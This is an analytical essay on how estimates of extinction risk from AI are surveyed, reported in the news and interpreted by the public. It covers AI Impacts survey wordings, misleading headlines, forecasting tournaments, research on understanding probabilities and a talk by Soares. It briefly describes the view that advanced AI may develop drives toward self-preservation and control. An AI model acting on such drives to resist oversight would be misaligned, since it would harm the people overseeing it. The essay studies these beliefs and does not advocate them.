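Some entries in the last column are limits calculated from the medians. If the median is 5%, at least half the answers are 5% or lower, so no more than half can be 10% or higher. Grace and colleagues give a range of 41.2% to 51.4% for the three extinction wordings of 2023. By the same reasoning, the 51.4%, which is more than half, must belong to the control wording.

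The choice of summary statistic also affects how much opinion seems to have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the threshold share on the outcomes question fell by ten percentage points and the mean fell by about a third, but the median didn't change. On the general wording, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A headline writer could report that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled in a year, although the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When many respondents answer 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

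Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the control wording should be no higher than answers about AI advances in general, but they are. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be due to chance, or to the common tendency to find a more specific story more believable. Chance was a reasonable explanation then, with about 150 answers to each wording. It is a much less reasonable one for 2023, because random variation would produce a gap as large as the one between that year's means less than one time in a hundred. The wording itself probably raised the answers.

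The outcomes question covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that very powerful AI exists, so it should have drawn higher figures than the extinction wordings. In 2023, however, its mean was 9%, while largely the same people later gave means of 14% to 19% for extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps people assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five. A reader who saw only the medians, which were mostly 5%, would not notice the inconsistency.

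### Half the engineers

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, said in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. Later that month they published an essay in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It opened by asking readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. The essay then said that half of the over 700 researchers in the 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI.

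The essay is one of ten citations that AI Impacts had listed by May 2023. Five were from the New York Times, and four others were from The Economist, Vox, Bloomberg and Politico.

The claim was roughly accurate. The talk's version matches the control wording, which had a median answer of 10%, so at least half of its respondents gave 10% or more. The essay's version could also rest on the 48% from the outcomes question, which is fair to round to "half" given a sampling error of about four points either way. The general wording would not support the claim, since fewer than half of its respondents gave 10% or more.

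But "over 700" is the number of people who responded to the survey as a whole. Only 162 people answered the question with the control wording, and 559 answered the outcomes question. The talk also shortened "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction", though the essay kept both. Neither version mentioned that 25% of respondents to the outcomes question gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero.

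The plane comparison makes the claim more vivid but less accurate. Like the Boeing comparison in Axios, it implies a kind of evidence that nobody has about AI. The engineers in the essay had built the plane, while the survey's respondents had published papers but hadn't necessarily worked on the leading systems. A flight ends within hours, but the two 2022 wordings of the extinction question had no deadline. The passengers stand to gain only a trip, whereas the survey's respondents gave, on average, a 50% chance to the two good outcomes and 31% to the two bad ones.

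The comparison understates the worry in one respect. If half the engineers said exactly 10% and the rest said less, their average would be below 10%. But the researchers' average answer to the control wording was 20.5%, because some gave far higher figures.

There is better evidence for the claim now than when Harris and Raskin made it. In the 2024 round, 51% of 1,489 people gave a probability of at least 10% across the three extinction wordings, and 26% gave at least 25%. The claim should still include the words "or disempowerment", and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

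### From the median to "researchers think"

Headlines about the 2023 survey in January 2024 mostly used the median. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* reported that "there is a 5 percent chance" according to over 1,500 researchers. No group of researchers had agreed on that figure. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and they disagreed widely about how much more. The 1,500 figure may refer to the roughly 1,560 respondents (57.8%) who gave at least 5% on the outcomes question.

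AI Impacts had summarized the results better in its own blog post, where it wrote that the median respondents gave 5% or more and that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more. That summary is hardly longer than BroBible's sentence, and it shows that participants disagreed.

Even careful readers of the survey make mistakes when describing it. Grace and colleagues describe the same threshold shares as "at least" 10% in some places and "greater than" 10% in others. AI Impacts' summary page for the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls that round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the previous round had 2,778 participants. In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but about 70% of them wanted it to have more priority than it does now.

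News reports have changed other surveys' findings in similar ways. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 separate risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged that 18 of these each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carries on as usual, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards in place, the number fell to five. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as "a 10 per cent chance" that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, which merges 18 probabilities into one and drops the "more than". If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. They surely aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't give the real total, but the total can't be lower than the largest single risk.

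An editor's choice of which survey answers to group together can change the figure readers see. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* told Romanian readers that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" it. Both reports appear to describe the same poll. If so, both figures can be right, because Sandle's includes researchers who want development to stop.

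A different question can make researchers sound barely worried. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This is compatible with the 51%, because a person can put a disaster at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, which 83% of respondents in the 2024 AI Impacts round considered a substantial or extreme concern.

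### Sponsors, framing and silent researchers

Critics of the 2023 survey made their case in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied there and at greater length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to those that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. The outcomes question does include that assumption, but the assumption doesn't explain the high figures, because the extinction questions omit it and their means were higher.

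Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asks about extinction without specifying how that would happen. Grace replies that people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses can show this to be false. That seems right, and it is reason enough to ask the question, but not to treat the 5% as a measurement of the danger. Grace herself writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

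The sponsorship complaint concerns Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which have both given money to AI Impacts and belong to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. She adds in the *FAQ* that this kind of work is easy to fund and that much of the money goes to respondents, at about $50 each, to attract people who wouldn't otherwise take part. A sponsor's views are a reason to examine the questions and data closely. AI Impacts has published both, so critics can look for signs of bias instead of inferring it from the funding.

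The most serious objection is about who responds. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracts junior people and those keen to be heard, and noted that the six venues leave out the main AI ethics conferences. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

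Grace has several replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought little or not at all about those effects gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

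These replies make it very unlikely that people worried about AI risk account for the 5% median. They do less to address refusals like Dietterich's, since someone may decline the survey out of distrust for its premises rather than lack of interest. Grace says about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any.

Nonresponse bias could also change the headline result more easily than its stability suggests. On the outcomes question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, but respondents were only 15% of the people invited. If fewer than about 49% of the other 85% would have given at least 5%, a difference of about nine percentage points from those who replied, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. It isn't clear that the people who didn't reply would have given lower answers, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)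 warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner and worry more, or they might expect it to go well.

Grace concedes that some respondents wrote in comments about disasters other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. A headline about a "5% risk of extinction" can therefore mislead even when the number is correct.

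### Forecasters who had more time

Dietterich doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts didn't ask them to in its 2022 questionnaire. It requested "current best guesses" and estimated that the questionnaire would take around 15 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gave people much longer to answer. In its 2022 tournament, 169 participants spent months estimating the likelihood of several threats to humanity, explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade each other. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. According to Shendruk, experts on existential risk in general had the highest median of any group,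 4.75%.

The experts' 3% is fairly close to the 5% that AI Impacts later found with the 100-year wording, especially since the tournament asked only about extinction. The superforecasters' figure was about an eighth of the AI experts', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record on extinction. Superforecasters also think serious harm from AI is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey of its standing panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

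Shendruk argues that combining such estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging reduces random errors but not errors that respondents share. With 1,321 answers as widely spread as those to the general wording, the random error in the mean is only about 0.6 percentage points. But if everyone has accepted the same unsound argument, whether alarming or reassuring, the average will contain that whole error however many people answer. The large sample therefore makes the survey a precise measure of respondents' answers, but it isn't evidence that those answers are right.

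Shared sources probably also explain an odd result from November 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI models answered 10% when given the general wording verbatim. Language models learn from text that includes news reports of these surveys, so their agreement with the researchers is not independent support.

### Why the researchers disagree

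A median doesn't show why one researcher answers 1% and another 50%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the reasons by asking people how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, we can always turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Describing these beliefs is more useful than reporting two percentages, because it identifies claims that the two sides could argue about and partly test.

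The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different aims will share some intermediate goals, including self-preservation. Field infers that explaining these ideas is the place to start. But worried people have more reason to learn about them, so unfamiliarity could be a result of low concern as much as a cause. He also recruited most of his safety researchers, about ten people, through a single fellowship programme.

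His survey could also support opposite headlines. In it, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The sentence that journalists are most likely to quote, which is in the abstract, also contains an error. It gives the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence as only 21%, but in the detailed results 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it.

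### Surveys and interviews

A survey figure avoids some of the faults of an interview figure. Everyone given the same wording answers the same question. AI Impacts promises anonymity, so respondents have less reason to soften or sharpen their answers than Hinton has on television. Its researchers also contact thousands of people without selecting them for their opinions. One survey team quoted by Tech Brew (2025) complained that the range of views in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", and a survey is a good way to show that range.

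The extinction questions still combine death and disempowerment in one event, and respondents don't state whether they are giving their own estimate or a combined one. Their answers are based on no more data than Hubinger's. With a survey, information can also be lost when somebody reduces hundreds of answers to one number.

A survey's greatest advantage is that it can show the spread of answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Most respondents agreed that the risk isn't zero, so Hanania slightly overstates the disagreement when he takes these figures as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. But the disagreement is real, and reporting only the 10% median would hide it.

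The quartiles also help put interviews in context. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Compared with the survey answers, Nanda's lower limit is ordinary and Irving's estimate is well inside the most worried quarter. The comparison is rough because both men were talking about extinction, while the survey also counted permanent disempowerment.

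## How people read a stated probability

A reader who learns that Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more still has to work out what the 10% means. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people interpret forecasts of rain, elections, illness and climate change. Their findings may not apply to "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone", because people may interpret a forecast about extinction differently from one about rain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people about AI in an experiment, but it tested how they come up with numbers, not how they interpret them.

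### A 30% chance of rain

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Respondents were given three options: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

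About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the answer that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did, and the most common answer there was that it would rain for 30% of the time. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black.

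Anyone who thinks the 30% refers to time or area believes it will definitely rain and is unsure only where or for how long. The interpretation people chose made little difference to when they said they would take an umbrella. Those who thought the percentage referred to days would take one at a 56% chance of rain, on average, and those who thought it referred to the region would at 51%.

Reading the percentage as a share of time makes no sense for extinction, but people could easily make two of the other mistakes about AI. A listener might think that a 10% risk means AI will kill 10% of people, which Hinton and Thompson took care to rule out on stage. Or she might think that one in ten AI researchers expects AI to kill everyone. This mistake seems easier to make about AI than about rain, because surveys of AI researchers do report shares of researchers. Pollsters could find out how common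 each mistake is by offering people a similar list of options.

The wording of the options can affect how people answer. In 1980, Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 people in Oregon, mostly students, what a 30% chance of rain meant. Only 3% chose rain for 30% of the time, and another 3% chose rain over 30% of the area. The correct option was longer and more carefully explained, but most of the students still got it wrong. They thought the 30% was the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, when it was the chance of rain at any one point in it. Murphy's team concluded that people understood the percentage but misunderstood which event it referred to.

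With p(doom), the speaker often hasn't defined the event either. Experts can answer a much more precise question when asked one. In October 2005, a survey reproduced in Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* asked specialists how likely bird flu was to become "an efficient human-to-human transmitter" in the next three years. It defined an efficient transmitter as one able to spread through at least two generations of human cases.

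Hearing more forecasts doesn't seem to help much. People who had lived with percentage forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the "days" interpretation (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations can make things worse. The Dutch weather service's website explained the percentage as the forecaster's certainty, beside a table that matched each percentage to how much of the country would get rain. American broadcasters have used such forecasts since 1965, but the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn found many people still took the percentage to mean how much of the area would get rain or how much of the time it would rain.

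Gigerenzer and colleagues blame misreadings on a missing reference class, the set of cases the percentage is about. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The researchers suggest always naming the reference class.

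An AI researcher can't calculate the risk of extinction from the frequency of past cases, because there is no set of past civilisations that built superintelligence. People have tried animal extinctions and earlier global transformations as reference classes, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI resembles past events far less than even the collapse of the Soviet Union resembled the events before it.

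A probability can be defined by bets instead of a reference class. Murphy and his colleague Robert Winkler wrote in 1971 that a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain would be equally happy to get three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. Gigerenzer's team objects that people still judge forecasters by their record over many days. That objection is fair for rain, but there will never be such a record for p(doom), so a definition based on bets, like the two tickets and the urn, is the only precise one available.

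A young woman in Athens put it more vividly: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." An AI researcher could similarly say that if she pictures 100 futures that fit everything she knows, AI kills everyone in ten of them. This makes clear that she doesn't mean 10% of people or 10% of researchers, though it doesn't tell listeners how much she knows.

### A chance mistaken for a share

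Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning. Many people in both parties were shocked when she lost, according to Good Authority, a political science website. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) suspected that the format of the forecasts was partly responsible. In a survey experiment with a national sample, they showed some people a hypothetical candidate's chance of winning and others the equivalent vote share with a margin of error. Those who saw the chance of winning were substantially more certain about who would win.

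A small lead in votes can mean a large chance of winning. Suppose a candidate is expected to win 52% of a two-way vote, with a margin of error of plus or minus four points. Her chance of winning is about 84%. If her expected share rises to 53%, her chance rises to about 93%. A reader used to polls may take the 84% as something like a share of the vote and imagine a landslide. A co-author's summary, also called *Projecting confidence*, presents this confusion as a possible explanation that needs more research. Pew Research Center, where Messing then worked, also reported that forecasts of the chance of winning can suggest a more decisive win.

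If people confuse chances with vote shares when they read AI risk figures, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would sound reassuring. A candidate with 10% of the vote is certain to lose, so these readers would conclude that the disaster won't happen.

The reaction to Hubinger's post suggests the opposite. Derbyshire said "oh my God" to the same 10%, and Axios described an online panic. How people read vague probabilities depends partly on how severe the outcome is, and here the outcome is everyone's death. The election experiment, which involved no catastrophe, gives good reason to expect that people will confuse chances with shares, but it is a poor guide to whether that confusion makes them more or less afraid of AI.

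Westwood and colleagues also concluded that forecasts reduce turnout. This lends some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that people will give up if they think disaster is unavoidable, since in both cases people do less because the outcome seems settled. But their fear applies to figures such as 95%, since somebody who treats a 10% risk as settled would give up because she expects to be safe.

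### Fifty-fifty

When surveys ask people to estimate the chance of something unlikely, such as dying from breast cancer, a surprising number answer 50%. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found that this "blip" appeared when people could write any number, but not when they chose from a scale with the options marked on it. The researchers concluded that some people who write 50 mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea.

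The blip at 50% can distort an average badly. Suppose 90 people put a risk at 4% on average, and another ten write 50 because they don't know. The mean for all 100 is 8.6%, more than double the average among people with an opinion. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, treated this as a problem for anyone who relies on such estimates and looked for ways to redistribute the surplus 50s across the scale.

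"What's your p(doom)?" is the kind of open question that produced the blip at 50%. Mostaque's 50% for an undefined period could be a considered estimate or a way of saying that nobody knows. Hinton's range on CBS, between "naught percent and 100 percent", made clear that he didn't know. If he had said 50%, he would have appeared on lists of p(doom) figures as one of the most worried people in the field.

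Listeners could also mistake a considered estimate of 50% for "I don't know." Someone who has carefully concluded that catastrophe is as likely as not is making an extremely alarming claim, but people who use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea may not hear it that way. A 10% answer is less open to this misunderstanding because nobody uses "ten-ninety" to mean that.

An interviewer could ask a researcher who states a p(doom) whether the number is a good estimate or the researcher doesn't know the chances. For *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people answered this question after judging their chances of living or dying in the next ten years.

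### "Unlikely" and "meaningful"

A researcher who wants to avoid these problems might use words instead of numbers. In its reports, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "unlikely" as a probability of at most 33%, "very unlikely" as at most 10%, and "very likely" as at least 90%.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They asked what probabilities the writers had in mind when they used terms such as "very likely". People's answers were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The answers matched the panel's definitions better when each term came with its numerical range.

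The improvement probably came from the numbers. In another experiment, 1,202 people saw probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Their interpretations matched the intended meanings better with numbers than with words alone, and adding words to the numbers did not improve the match further.

Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone could correctly call that "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Judging by Budescu's study, listeners would probably think she meant more than 10%. They might still feel reassured, because "very unlikely" also sounds like advice not to worry, whereas Christiano's "meaningful risk" sounds like a call to act. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words convey implied recommendations more clearly than probabilities, while numbers convey probabilities more clearly than recommendations.

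A speaker's tone can suggest a much lower risk than the number they give. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about the chance of human extinction from AI. When the interviewer asked if she meant there was no chance, she said it was maybe 15%. Her figure was higher than the one that caused a panic when it came from Hubinger. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, paraphrased the exchange in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as an example of how smart people can be badly calibrated about low probabilities.

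### Ranges and trust

Weather forecasters usually give a single temperature without saying how sure they are. As Joslyn explains, a high of 53 degrees is the middle of a range of possible temperatures, say 49 to 56. A researcher who says "10%" also leaves out her uncertainty. Giving a range would be more open, but she might worry that people would trust her less.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether people trust figures less when told how uncertain they are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and ran one of the experiments on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range.

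This suggests that a researcher could say "somewhere between 5% and 20%" without losing much credibility. But the experiments were about facts that somebody could in principle measure, such as how many people are out of work, and the ranges were fairly narrow. Leike's 10–90% covers four-fifths of the scale, and the experiments don't show whether a range that wide would make him seem admirably honest or completely uninformed.

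Collins and Mandel studied how credible people found forecasters once the outcome was known. When a forecaster had called an event improbable and it happened anyway, people found her more credible if she had used a number instead of words. The reverse was true when the event didn't happen. The format made no difference for forecasts of high probability.

The comparison with AI works for only one outcome, because if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to judge the forecast. If Hubinger's ten years pass safely, the relevant result is the one for improbable events that didn't happen. It suggests that he would look slightly better in 2036 if he had written "unlikely" instead of giving a number, even though the word is vaguer.

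### One in 30 million

People have particular trouble with very small probabilities. During its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 5%.

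The researchers then gave people from the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin flip, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They asked about extinction again, this time having people fill in the X in a "1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

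| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Nobody who has a settled view of a risk would change it by a factor of 600,000 because of the form of the question. So most of these people probably had no particular number in mind, and neither median is a good measure of what they believed.

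The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the researchers left out the rarest examples in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as it could be. People answering in percentages may express that as 1% or 2%. That would fit an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%. But the median in that survey was about 15%, so surveys can differ widely even when all the answers are percentages.

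A better test would separate the two changes. Some people would see the rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others would answer in odds after seeing more common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If the estimates stayed low only with the rare examples, people were probably copying the scale of the examples.

Examples can also make estimates more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000. She could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning, but there is no similar comparison for AI. Karger doesn't claim that examples help on average.

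When he gave the interview, the institute hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expects both groups to be less affected than the public, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the format changed the public's answer by a factor of 600,000, so a much smaller effect could still lower the experts' answer a lot. If the change of format divided the AI experts' 3% by only 600, a thousandth of the effect on the public, they would answer 1 in 20,000. Until somebody tests this, it is hard to know how much the experts' 3% depends on the percentage format.

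Small percentages may not give readers much sense of scale. Someone who treats 3% and 0.3% as equally small misses a tenfold difference in expected deaths. The gap between 50% and 60% looks bigger but changes expected deaths by only a fifth. Format may also affect how alarming a risk sounds. Some people who discussed the experiment thought that 0.1% sounds low and "one in a thousand" sounds high, although they are the same probability. If they are right, an editor could make Hubinger's claim more alarming by writing "one in ten" instead of "10%".

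### Uncertainty and failure rates

Even a listener who understands the event and the percentage may misjudge what the number is based on. Axios reporters write that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people, and that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a drug or a nuclear reactor. Regulators have test results for drugs and reactors, and a listener used to risk figures based on tests may assume that Hubinger's is too.

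Suppose engineers have launched a rocket design 1,000 times, and it has exploded 100 times. They put the risk that the next rocket will explode at 10%, and one more launch will change that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Nobody has ever launched the second design. An engineer who has studied the drawings is 80% sure that it is sound, in which case she expects 1% of launches to fail. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case 46% would fail. Her overall risk for the first launch is also 10% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46%), but it behaves very differently afterwards:

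| | Tested rocket | Untested rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on the next launch | 10% | 10% |
| Risk on the launch after that, if the next one succeeds | 10% | 6.4% |
| Chance of at least one explosion in ten launches | 65% | 28% |

A single discovery could also move the second engineer's estimate to 1% or 46% overnight. A p(doom) figure is much more like her estimate, so Hendrycks's change from about 20% to above 80% doesn't necessarily mean that he had been incompetent or that something terrible had happened.

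Gold contrasts Hubinger's figure with epidemiologists' estimates during the COVID pandemic. The epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks for comparison and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold thinks most people without technical training, including journalists, miss the difference. He offers no data, but the guess is reasonable because Hubinger has an expert's job title.

Listeners may still be right to be alarmed, since a passenger has equally good reason to get off either rocket before the next launch. The source of the number matters more when the owners decide what to do next. The owners of the tested rocket need to redesign it, while the owners of the untested one should first look for the flaw, since they may find with little effort that there isn't one. A 10% risk that "only expresses uncertainty" is therefore worth investigating further, but in the meantime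 people should still treat it as 10%.

That defence of the listener assumes that the researcher has weighed the possibilities and arrived at 10%. If she says "10%" only to mean that she can't rule the disaster out, her real credence could be 1% or 30%, and the passenger can't rely on the figure. A host could check whether she has weighed the possibilities by using the two-ticket test and asking what discovery would move her to 1% or to 50%. If she has, she should be able to answer both questions.

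## Whether coverage changes what the public believes

Hubinger's reply had about 40 million views within two days, and some readers probably misunderstood the 10% in one of these ways. The view count doesn't show that the reply changed anyone's mind about AI. To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers can question people before and after they hear it, or show it to some people and not to others. Once millions have heard it, researchers have to rely on polls taken before and after it spread.

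*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) mentions an argument that experts' public statements make people more aware of existential risk, although experts may discuss this risk more than it appears in actual incidents. Such an effect on awareness seems likely, but there is little direct evidence of its size, and almost none about the effect of percentages in particular.

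### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Audience members could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

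The survey question used AI Impacts' general wording about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional probabilities. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 people. Among those 89, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

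The median makes the change look bigger than it was. In the middle of the scale, each range is 20 points wide, so the reported median could only stay the same or jump by 20 points. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

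| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People's first answers had no clear relation to how much they knew, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only in the second survey, and someone who has just listened to an author for an hour may decide she knew less beforehand than she had thought. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

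The audience had also chosen to be there. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the risk at around 50%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' version in 2023. And 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title may be easier to persuade than other people, or harder if most of them made up their minds long ago. The results don't show how a typical television viewer would respond.

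Missing answers are another problem, because people who weren't impressed may have left early or ignored the second survey. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey hadn't changed their minds, the average rise for all 129 would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The lack of a control group also makes it hard to tell what caused the rise. Unrelated news probably didn't, since everything happened in about an hour, but people sometimes change an answer just because they have had more time to think. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give a higher figure after a talk arguing that AI could kill everyone. They could have dealt with both problems by randomly assigning people to this event or to an equally long one that presented the opposing case. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the change may not have lasted.

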